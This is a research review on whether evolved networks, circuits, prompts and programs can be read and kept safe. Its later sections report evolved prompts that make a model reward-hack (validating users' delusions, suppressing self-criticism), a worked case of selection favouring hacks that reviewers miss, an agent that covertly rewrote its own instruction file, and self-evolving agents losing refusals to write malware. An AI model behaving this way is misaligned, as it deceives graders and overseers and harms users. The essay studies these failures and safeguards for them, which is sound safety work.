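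An older experiment supports the idea that a fixed target matters more than a gradient. Kumar and colleagues describe how Woolley and Stanley used NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as explicit targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. If size is a sign of fracture, evolution with an objective produces fracture too. But size is only an indirect sign, and the experiment also removed the human visitors, so the target may not explain the whole difference.

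Selection may also have favoured tidy networks directly. After picking a parent, a visitor saw its mutated offspring. If most mutations wrecked the picture, there was little worth choosing and the lineage was likely to end, so networks whose weights could change without destroying the image would have had more descendants. Kumar and colleagues measured nearly the same robustness when they changed one weight at a time. Breeding had therefore in effect selected the evolved networks to do well on that test, while the SGD copies had no comparable preparation.

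Training a copy of the skull with ES, which Kumar and colleagues didn't do, could help separate these explanations. Like Picbreeder, ES favours networks that keep working when their weights change, but it can do so with a fixed target. If the ES copy were as tidy as the original, robustness to mutation would be the likely cause. If it were as chaotic as the SGD copy, the order of discovery or the visitors' taste would look more important.

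The wiring may also matter. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept a Picbreeder network's sparse pattern of connections, randomised the other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Many of its neurons became symmetric, though it never matched the original's organisation. Success was fragile, and Kumar and colleagues had failed in all three attempts to train the skull's original architecture with SGD.

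Do and colleagues also pruned an ordinary dense network by repeatedly finding neurons with nearly identical images, removing one of each pair, and retraining. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its neurons more orderly. They scored each network by the share of its weights that they could change while an AI model still recognised the object. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero, so which connections remain matters more than how many. For each image, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell when they added or removed a few. A weight with no visible effect on the image also counts towards the score, so a high score may reflect redundancy rather than meaningful control.

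Picbreeder combined all of these influences, so the skull comparison can't separate their effects. The evidence so far suggests that networks become easier to read because of pressures that either kind of training can include, such as a reward for regularity or a limit on connections. It gives little reason to expect networks to be easier to read just because they evolved.

### The same evolution in three kinds of network

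An earlier experiment makes this clearer by keeping the search method the same and varying the type of network. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) evolved agents to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each agent had four sensors with a blind spot in the middle, so it had to watch a block for several steps and remember what it had seen. Some agents were recurrent neural networks, which feed part of their output back in as memory. Others were LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, and the rest were Markov Brains, which are networks of logic gates. Each had ten memory nodes, except the LSTMs, which had two sets of ten.

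Hintze and colleagues ran 400 populations of each kind of network for 10,000 generations. Agents that handled all 64 starting positions correctly evolved in 154 of the Markov Brain runs, 130 of the recurrent network runs and 64 of the LSTM runs. The comparison uses only these agents, so differences in performance can't explain differences in their memories.

To see what the agents remembered, Hintze and colleagues used a measure from information theory, building on work such as *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012). It counts how much an agent's internal state reveals about the world beyond what its sensors already show:

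R = H(W : B | S)

where W is the state of the world, B the agent's internal state and S its sensor readings. They calculated this for each memory node and each of three facts about a block, which were its size, its direction of movement and whether it was to the left or right. The calculation needs only a record of the agent's states, so it works on logic gates as well as on neurons.

They called information "smeared" if one node held several facts or several nodes held the same fact. For a node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size, they compared the facts in pairs and added up the smaller value of each pair, which gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A node that held only one fact would score zero. (The score also doubles if a node holds twice as much about everything, so it partly reflects the amount of information as well as its arrangement.)

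The Markov Brains mostly kept each fact in a few nodes, the LSTMs spread it more widely, and the recurrent networks spread it the most. Hintze and colleagues conclude that this spreading made the neural networks more vulnerable to noise in their sensors. Evolution produced all three kinds, so information can end up spread across many nodes even without gradient descent. The wiring may explain the difference, since each Markov Brain gate could read at most four values, while every node in the recurrent network was connected to every node in the next layer.

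### Evolving modules by charging for connections

A designer can also make selection favour sparse wiring. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. When selection rewarded only performance, the networks usually didn't divide into modules. When it also favoured lower connection costs, they became much more modular, often with separate parts for the two sides. Modularity emerged as a side effect because a network that handles two separate problems needs few connections between the parts that solve them. These networks also adapted faster to new tasks than those selected only for performance.

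In a close parallel from gradient training, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) finds readable mechanisms in transformers with few nonzero weights. Adding a connection cost to the fitness function is therefore a promising option for developers who want a readable evolved network, but it works only if evolution can change the wiring. ES in its usual form adds noise to every weight of a fixed network, so it would almost never set a weight to exactly zero, and developers would need a separate pruning step to do that.

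### Looking inside ES-trained language models

It is unclear whether anyone has applied sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis to a language model trained by ES. The published comparisons of ES with GRPO that looked beyond test scores mainly measured how much the weights and output probabilities changed. Neither measurement shows whether a feature identified in the original model still means the same thing after ES has slightly changed nearly every weight.

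A rough calculation suggests that many features would survive a short run. After Hoy and colleagues' first task, each weight had drifted by about 0.0014. If the weights in a layer were typically about 0.02 in size, random changes of this size would alter the layer's output by about 7%, rising to about 14% after all four tasks. But these errors can build up across layers, and even a small shift could cause a monitor to fail if it depends on a feature crossing a fixed threshold.

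Gemma-2-2B would be a convenient model for a direct test, because sparse autoencoders for every layer are already public. A researcher could fine-tune one copy with ES and another with GRPO, then add random noise to a third copy's weights until they had moved as far as the ES copy's. Running the original autoencoders on all three would show how well the old features still describe each model. If the autoencoders failed equally on the ES and noisy copies, drift in the weights would explain the failure. If they still reconstructed the activations well, the researcher would also need to ablate some important features to check that each still had the same effect on the model's answers. The researcher could instead train new autoencoders on the ES copy, but would then have to work out again what each feature represents.

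## Reading evolved programs, prompts and circuits

Probes and sparse autoencoders examine the activations of a neural network. A written prompt or a Python program has no activations, but a person may be able to read it directly. This works only if everything that affects its behaviour is written down, which was far from true of a circuit evolved on a chip in the 1990s.

### A circuit for telling two tones apart

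In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used 100 cells in one corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose small logic cells can be rewired by software. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. The genome was a string of 1,800 bits that set all the functions and connections.

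The circuit had to output 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves against a clock, but Thompson provided none. A cell responds in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The program loaded each of 50 candidates onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Small measurement effects gave some points to circuits that just copied the input to the output, and the search could not improve on these circuits until Thompson rescaled the voltages so that copying scored zero. The run took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

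### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson then looked for the cells that affected the output. Tracing every path that could reach the output ruled out about half of the cells and wires. A program then set the cells to a constant 0 or 1, one at a time, and kept each change if performance didn't drop. This method, which interpretability researchers also use on neural networks, is called ablation. It left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

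Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. Holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The ablation also missed some cells that mattered, because fixing any one of them did too little harm for the program to detect. Fixing all of them at once did noticeable harm. Thompson had to check these cases by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

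The wiring diagram was correct, but it left out physical effects that mattered. The chip's designers meant each cell to act as a logic gate that outputs 0 or 1, but a cell is a group of transistors that can also produce voltages in between. Because selection acted on measurements of the real chip, any physical effect that raised the score could become part of the solution, even if the diagram had no symbol for it.

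This made the circuit depend on its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but heating or cooling it further shifted the frequencies at which it switched. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that candidates relying on the quirks of one chip would have lower fitness.

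Interest in such circuits has revived since open-source tools made newer chips easier to reprogram at this level. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* repeats the tone experiment on a current chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved two other analogue circuits and studied how well they withstood changes in temperature and position.

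### How much later analysis explained

Researchers later worked out most of Thompson's circuit, but not the mechanism at its centre. They began by drawing it as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. A high input breaks the feedback loops in most of the circuit, and those parts settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. The input stays high for thousands of times longer than that, and nothing in the circuit switches during that time. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output takes the correct value for how long the pulse lasted.

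Something must have stored that length while the circuit was inactive. The researchers monitored its power consumption, probed its internal signals and built a detector for very brief pulses, but found no activity. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip.

They also traced the circuit back to its first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. That ancestor's parent did not respond, but the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed details such as the source of an input that a cell ignored. A reviewer comparing logic diagrams through the evolutionary history would have seen no change at the step where the ability appeared.

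The unconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, which helps explain why they mattered. Changing those signals' delays in a simulation had a similar effect to disturbing the cells.

Even this incomplete explanation helped settle whether the circuit could work for months and then fail, an important safety question that a five-second fitness test can't answer. Every cycle of the input returns the circuit to the same fixed state, so a fault is very unlikely to build up over time. A developer can sometimes rule out a particular failure without understanding the whole system.

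Other evolved circuits have also been hard to understand. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell found that later analysis often could not explain the oscillators they evolved, even when the designs kept to the rules. Human designers avoid this problem by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts interact. Thompson deliberately left out such restrictions, giving up readability so that evolution could use the silicon more efficiently.

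### Evolving a prompt

Prompts are a much more favourable case, because they are written in ordinary language. Biddulph and Carroll studied them with an evolutionary method called GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. It uses two language models. The executor performs a task by following a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and the optimiser rewrites that prompt. Starting with a single prompt, GEPA repeats four steps:

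1. It picks a parent from the pool of prompts.
2. The executor uses this prompt on ten training tasks.
3. The optimiser reads the prompt, the tasks, the answers and their rewards, and writes a new version.
4. The executor tries the new version on the same ten tasks. If the average reward rises, GEPA scores the new prompt on 50 further validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

GEPA picks parents only from prompts with the best score on at least one validation task, and it picks those that lead on more tasks more often. If three prompts lead on 30, 15 and 5 tasks, GEPA picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. This stops GEPA from using its whole budget on one early success. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation reward, with the executor's weights unchanged.

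Biddulph and Carroll used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the executor and three stronger models as optimisers. For comparison, they trained the executor's weights by reinforcement learning on the same rewards.

They deliberately put a flaw in each reward. In the first task, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In another, users asked about delusional ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically. In the word-chain task, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own links. The grader read this criticism, so an honest answer risked a lower score. The table shows the prompts with the highest flawed reward, including one for each of six types of hint:

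| Task | Flawed reward | True reward | How often the model hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

A model can carry out any of these hacks without first reasoning in writing. Biddulph and Carroll chose them because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is weakest against such hacks. They expect prompts to have no particular advantage for complicated hacks that require written reasoning.

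### How openly the prompts described the hacks

Many of the prompts were blunt. The best word-chain prompt told the executor never to "express doubt about your own answer". The best prompt for delusional ideas sorted users into believers and sceptics, and told the executor to validate whatever the believers thought.

To measure this, Biddulph and Carroll took the cases in which a model had hacked and asked another language model whether the hack was stated in the prompt (for GEPA) or in the model's written reasoning (for reinforcement learning). Two people who labelled a sample agreed with the judging models 88% of the time. Among models that hacked often in the word-chain task, the prompt stated the hack in 93% of cases when GEPA's optimiser had instructions to look for hacks, while the reasoning stated it in 1% of cases under reinforcement learning. For delusional ideas, the reinforcement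 learning models that hacked most stated the hack in 45% of cases. With a different judge, this would have been about 75%, still below the figure for the prompts.

The instruction to look for hacks makes the comparison harder to interpret. Biddulph and Carroll added it to most runs because the optimisers seemed to avoid proposing hacks, probably because of their alignment training. In the misleading-hints task, the instruction made almost no difference to how openly the prompts described the hack. In each of the other tasks, only one run without the instruction produced prompts that caused hacking more than 60% of the time. In the word-chain task, the prompts from that run stated the hack in just 32% of cases. One task therefore provides good evidence that prompts describe hacks openly without the instruction, but the others provide very little.

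A prompt can also describe a hack that the executor doesn't carry out. In the setting with misleading hints, 30 of the 56 prompts that caused little hacking still contained instructions to hack. Most of these 30 had an instruction to repeat an earlier answer, but the user's message had an instruction not to rely on that answer. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's instruction in one such case, the average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87. A prompt's text is therefore evidence of what behaviour the optimiser favoured, but the executor has to be tested to find out what it will do.

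### Deleting the hack

Because the hack is in the text, a developer can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model do this and called the process sanitisation. It lowered the flawed reward, raised the true reward and reduced hacking. In the word-chain task, they compared a sanitiser that knew which hack to remove with one that had only a general definition of hacking (means ± standard errors):

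| Word-chain prompt | True reward | How often the model hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Before sanitisation | 0.392 ± 0.051 | 47.0 ± 9.9% |
| Sanitiser knew the hack | 0.492 ± 0.034 | 24.7 ± 5.8% |
| Sanitiser had a general definition | 0.412 ± 0.056 | 43.4 ± 9.9% |

The general sanitiser left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it lacked the context that users had asked for criticism. A reviewer without that context could make the same mistake even if the sentence were clear. In the other tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

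Reinforcement learning leaves no prompt sentence to delete, but in two of the three tasks it earned more reward than any prompt did. It also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the executor. Biddulph and Carroll then combined the methods by giving the optimiser answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning. This raised the word-chain reward by 0.18 and turned some of what that model had learned into readable instructions.

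Long prompts are harder to check because many of their instructions do nothing. Biddulph and Carroll removed pieces and measured the reward after each removal, much as Thompson fixed the cells of his circuit. In every task, they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward and the description of the hack. One prompt shrank from 742 characters to 208, and its reward fell from 0.90 to 0.87.

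### Hints that work like unconnected cells

A few prompts caused hacking without describing it. One called the executor "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the executor then copied the answer from a fake grading script more often. Another told it to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led it to support delusions with pseudoscience. Like Thompson's unconnected cells, these phrases had effects that nobody could have traced from the explicit instructions.

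Most of these cases appeared after sanitisation had removed the main instruction but left traces of it. Hacking still fell, though not to zero. Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful reader would notice the odd wording and delete it. That seems reasonable for a prompt of a few hundred words, but odd wording would be harder to spot in a large collection of prompts and code.

Faults that the executor already has also tend not to appear in evolved prompts. In an early version of the word-chain task, the executor rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt, so adding an instruction against self-criticism gave a prompt no advantage in the search.

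GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes every mutation in plain language, not because they are evolved. Biddulph and Carroll note that some methods search directly for effective strings of tokens, with or without gradients, and find prompts that work but look like gibberish.

### Programs written by language models

The same is true of evolved programs. A user of AlphaEvolve, for example, supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* notes that the system can't modify the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve then samples earlier programs, prompts language models for changes, runs the results and returns only the best working programs to its database. To keep the database varied, it can also sort programs by features such as length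 and complexity, so it may preserve some long or complicated programs on purpose.

Language models write code with meaningful names, comments and familiar structures, so it is much easier to follow than Thompson's bits. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve Python functions that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. To learn about the players, the researchers studied the simplest programs that predicted well rather than the best predictors. They treated each program as a hypothesis about how the players choose, since a readable program can predict behaviour without working the way the player does.

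They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, a formula based on counting symbols:

E = (n₁/2) · (N₂/n₂) · (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ are their total numbers of appearances. The taxi-fare formula a·x + b has an effort of about 12. Adding a surcharge c for rides over 5 km gives a·x + b + c·(x > 5), which has an effort of about 59. This small patch makes the formula about five times as complex by this measure. The score doesn't depend on whether names and comments are accurate, so misleading ones don't worsen it.

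### How evolved programs grow

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four systems that evolve code with language models. Each run had 100 rounds. On mathematical problems, the best program typically grew to 1.33 times its original length and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On competitive programming problems, where the starting programs were already long, neither length nor the number of constants changed much.

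The added constants are a bigger obstacle to understanding than the added length. A program may contain the number 0.3718 with no explanation of why it has that value. Many of these numbers are probably just the result of tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their constants, using a standard optimiser and 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this equalled or beat the final result of the whole run. A developer who wants readable code could therefore stop evolving early and tune the constants separately, which would also show which numbers came from tuning.

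About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. The median winning program was only six edits from its starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming, so a reviewer could read every step. But most edits combined at least two kinds of change, and longer runs may leave longer histories.

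Some of the behaviour may also come from code outside the evolved text, which a reviewer would need to check as well. Edits that brought in external code were the most likely to improve the score, although there were only 104 of them.

Evolved programs need to be tested on new cases as well as read. On the competitive programming problems, two of the four systems produced programs that overfitted to the public tests at least 30% of the time. In one case, the public score rose while the rating on private tests fell by 1,610 points.

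### If selection favoured code that reviewers misread

None of these experiments rewarded a prompt or program for confusing its readers. Biddulph and Carroll sanitised their prompts after the search had finished, so prompts with subtler hacks had no advantage during the search. They would have an advantage if a human or language-model reviewer rejected suspicious candidates in every round.

Suppose that 90% of hacks are written plainly and 10% obscurely. A reviewer catches 95% of the plain ones and half of the obscure ones. The hacks that pass become parents, and their offspring inherit both the hack and the style:

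| Round | Obscure share of hacks before review | Share of hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 53% | 71% |
| 3 | 92% | 54% |

The reviewer's skill stays the same, but the remaining hacks are the ones the reviewer tends to miss. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this with evolved code. The effect would depend on how often language models write misleading code and how reliably that code passes from parent to child.

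Comments can mislead a reviewer especially easily. They don't change what a program computes, so the fitness score doesn't penalize inaccurate ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's misleading comment about its log format is an example. A reviewer could first delete the comments and replace the names with neutral ones, then compare what the code does with what the original text claimed. The code would be slower to read, but a false description could no longer help a hack pass review.

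A review that never affects which programs breed also gives obscure programs no advantage. But a developer who rejects the final program and reruns the search until one passes is selecting on the reviewer's verdict. If every run produces a program that exploits a flaw in the fitness measure, and the reviewer misses 5% of them, the chance that at least one gets through reaches 51% after 14 runs. Developers should record how many runs they rejected before one passed, and fix the flaw in the fitness measure before trying again.

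## Testing and correcting a system that keeps evolving

A reviewer who approves an evolved program has checked only one version of it. If the search continues, or if an agent keeps rewriting its own memory and tools while people use it, the approval may not hold for later versions. The developer then has to decide how long a test result stays valid and what to do when it expires.

### How a safety certificate expires

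Sheth and colleagues borrow the observer from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, for whom later products keep getting harder to predict (novelty) but watching longer helps (learnability). They add the observer's estimate of risk:

R_t(A_s) = E[h(A_s) | M_t]

Here A_s is the product that appears at a later time *s*, h is the harm it does, and M_t is what the observer has learned by time *t*. A product counts as acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if there are later times *s* and *u*, with *u* after *s*, such that

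R_t(A_s) ≤ ε and R_t(A_u) > ε

Suppose a company evolves delivery robots and accepts up to €5 of expected damage per robot per day. After testing generation 20, its engineers expect €2 of damage from generation 21 and €9 from generation 60, whose robots will probably be faster. The tests justify releasing generation 21 but not generation 60.

Both estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*, so these engineers can predict when the certificate will expire. The formula doesn't cover a more dangerous case, in which nobody could predict the expiry date. At generation 20, the engineers might estimate that generation 60 would also be safe, doing €4 of damage, but later testing might show that it does €9. In symbols, R_t(A_u) ≤ ε but R_u(A_u) > ε.

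Sheth and colleagues cite a reported case involving OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. One OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. Nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

### Whether novelty makes later products more harmful

A product can be hard to predict without being dangerous. A program that invented increasingly strange wallpaper patterns could satisfy the novelty condition for as long as it ran and never hurt anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their parallel condition for alignment, which measures distance from human values instead of harm, similarly doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

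Novelty weakens old evidence. If the robots of generation 60 move in ways the engineers have never seen, tests of generation 20 are a poor guide to them. The engineers must then rely on general assumptions, such as how much damage a robot of that weight could do. For a system that evolves wallpaper, such assumptions are reassuring because wallpaper can do little harm. How long a certificate stays valid therefore depends on what the products can do as well as how much they change.

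Developers can certify a limit that applies to every program the search produces. For example, a sandbox without internet access limits the harm even from programs that nobody foresaw. This works only until a program finds a way out, so developers still have to test the sandbox against more capable programs. That is a narrower job than predicting everything those programs might do.

Learnability is also a reason to expect retesting to help, because it implies that an observer who has watched through generation 59 will predict generation 60 better than one who stopped at generation 20. But the definition sets no minimum for the improvement in prediction, so a tiny one would satisfy it.

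### Trading safety against speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues argue, without deriving it, that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their main example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These figures could result from a trade-off or from nobody checking the registry carefully. The wallpaper program is a counterexample to the strict version of the claim, since it could run faster and produce stranger patterns without becoming less safe.

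A weaker version does follow if people have to check every product. Suppose a search makes N products a week, each takes *c* hours to check, and the reviewers have H hours a week between them. They can check everything only if Nc ≤ H. A faster search raises N, and unfamiliar products probably raise *c*. But the developer can raise H by hiring more reviewers, or lower *c* by giving them better tools.

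Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested a stricter rule for accepting updates in agents that learn to trade on simulated markets. The rule cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of improvements that the agents missed rose from 0% to 16.5%. An update counted as harmful if the agent later traded worse, so both figures concern trading performance. The checks used to accept or reject updates agreed with later results only about 56% of the time. When checks are this unreliable, a cautious rule rejects many good updates along with the bad ones. A better check might reduce both kinds of error.

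### Agents that became less safe as they improved

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested language-model agents before and after the agents had improved themselves. They looked at changes to an agent's model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the sequence of steps it follows. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen is a set of 160 requests for malicious software. Higher figures are safer:

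| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter general model | Safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter coding model | Safe answers, HarmBench | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| Weights of the same coding model | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory of an agent using a 480-billion-parameter model | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% |
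| Workflow around a 72-billion-parameter model | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The models whose weights changed had learned by solving coding problems they invented themselves. The agent with a memory had spent three rounds repairing software and writing down strategies that worked. Its success rate on a sample of those repairs rose from 46% to 60%, and nothing in the task required it to become more willing to write malware.

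In the workflow experiment, a search program revised the workflow's steps for 20 rounds to raise its coding scores. The final workflow generated three solutions and tended to choose the most complete one. When asked for malware, this harmless-looking workflow could therefore choose a version that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

To test tool reuse, Shao and colleagues gave each of eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task led the agent to write a tool, such as one for unpacking an archive file. The second gave the agent an opportunity to reuse that tool where it could do damage, such as on an archive built to overwrite system files. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The study didn't include agents that didn't reuse tools, so this figure doesn't show how much of the unsafe behavior came from the evolution of tools.

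Shao and colleagues also tried simple repairs. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter general model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a safety dataset raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%. This recovered most of the drop from its original 64.0%, but it was only 13 more safe answers out of 400 requests. Telling the agent with a memory to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's choosing step raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

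### Separating evolution from further training

Gradient descent changed the weights in these experiments, so the first three rows of the table aren't evidence about evolutionary search, and they may not be evidence about self-improvement either. Shao and colleagues took the correct solutions that the coding model had produced during self-training and used them to fine-tune the original model with ordinary supervised learning. The original model's HarmBench score was 70.5%. It fell to 63.5% after self-training and to 52.25% after supervised fine-tuning, so self-training did less damage in this one comparison. None of the fine-tuning data was explicitly harmful, which suggests that further training on harmless material can erode safety by itself.

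Fine-tuning can't explain the results for memory and workflows, because the weights didn't change. But the memory test compared a prompt without notes to a prompt with them, so adding unrelated text might have had some of the same effect.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of changes outside an agent's weights. Its agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with 89 linked files of emails, calendars, health records and other personal data. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first does five ordinary tasks, gets feedback on how well it completed them, and may update one part of itself: its operating instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills. It then does five more tasks, which it can complete safely, with updating switched off. For comparison, an identical agent that never updated itself does the same later tasks.

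The failures occur because the agent applies once-useful lessons too widely, not because anyone attacks it or asks it to be unsafe. For example, an agent that users had praised for thoroughness might give a stranger details that only a doctor needed. One evolved tool removed private information only when the agent specifically asked it to.

Das and colleagues found that, across three recent language models, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%) and the unchanged agents failed none. The zero is a result of how they chose the tests. They started with tasks that an unchanged agent had handled safely, then revised each one up to five times, looking for a version that only the evolved agent failed. This is a reasonable way to find failures, but it can't show how common they are.

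A fairer count includes every version of every task, even those the search discarded. In that count, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Only the evolved agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one failed in 242. If updating never made an agent safer, those 242 cases would be chance differences between runs, and chance would probably account for a similar number of the 514. Evolution still increased failures overall, though by much less than the count of 316 to 0 suggests. It also raised the share of later tasks that the agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2% in the selected tests, so a developer who looked only at performance would have kept the updates.

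### When to test again

Safety has declined at different rates in different experiments. When Shao and colleagues repeated the self-training and tested the model every ten steps, the share of safe answers fell gradually over 200 steps. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked agents that learn through memory and found that attacks on them succeeded much more often soon after learning began. The success rate then levelled off, but no model returned to its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

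A simulated customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiments changed more suddenly. Its safety was stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The test used only ten queries, but it shows that a safety result can be out of date within ten rounds. Besides testing on a fixed schedule, a developer could retest soon after learning starts and after any update that follows an unusually high reward.

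*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a 1% decline in safety per generation is easy to miss but adds up to about 40% after 50 generations, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. This is a calculation, not a measurement, and real agents may not decline so evenly. But it shows why testers shouldn't compare each generation only with its parent. If an agent refuses 99% of dangerous requests and its offspring refuse 98%, a tester needs about 2,350 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the decline continues at that rate, comparing the tenth generation with the original takes only about 90 requests per version.

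*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) defines safety degradation as the average probability of refusal falling more than a fixed amount below the original model's. Someone has to have tested the original thoroughly.

### What researchers have tested and what they have proposed

| Option | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People choose the parents | In use for breeding pictures, proposed as a safeguard for agents |
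| Learned evaluators | Tested over ten generations of small programs |
| Layered review | Automatic monitor tested, full system with human reviewers proposed |
| Tests and safeguards that evolve | Safeguards tested on fixed benchmarks, evolution alongside an agent proposed |
| Limits on change per generation | Tested for preserving skills, proposed for safety |
| Lineage records and rollback | Proposed |

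### People and learned evaluators

Lehman suspects that safe exploration may be impossible without some human oversight. A system can learn what is unsafe from an accurate model of the world, from examples of every kind of danger, or from an overseer who stops unsafe actions, and each requires human knowledge or time. He suggests that people could choose which robots breed and also step in while a robot is acting.

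Fatigue quickly limits how many evolved systems a person can inspect. At ten seconds each, one person would need 51 hours to look at the 18,274 robots in an average run of Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment, and a ten-second look wouldn't reveal a rare fault. Lehman mentions spreading the work over many people, but they may not coordinate what they select for.

A learned evaluator that stands in for people can only be as good as the evidence it receives. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small grid world where an agent must reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Two updated versions of the agent reach the destination with the same score in the same number of steps, but one knocks the sushi aside. A rule based only on score and steps must accept both or reject both, whatever its threshold.

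For each proposed update, DoppelVet searches for an alternative that gets exactly the same score but behaves visibly differently, and runs both from the same starting point. A language model then judges whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. It judges the pair twice, in opposite orders, because the order can sway its judgement. If the two verdicts conflict, or there is no suitable alternative, DoppelVet leaves the agent unchanged.

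Duan and colleagues ran this method for ten generations on small programs in grid worlds. The share of runs that became less safe at any point fell from 30.39% to 0.43%, and the system kept 89.58% of the safe updates. This is the best result so far for checking updates before an agent adopts them, and the loss of improvements was modest. But the programs came from small sets that a computer could search completely. With memories written in ordinary language, the method was less accurate at telling harmful updates from safe ones. It also works only where the developer can replay a situation exactly.

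### A review budget

Sheth and colleagues propose the same kind of layered review as Google DeepMind's plan, with a monitor that needs little compute in front of a reviewer that needs more. Das and colleagues tested a monitor that could serve as the first layer. It reads an agent's written reasoning and looks for risks that the agent raised but never resolved. On one model, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (10%).

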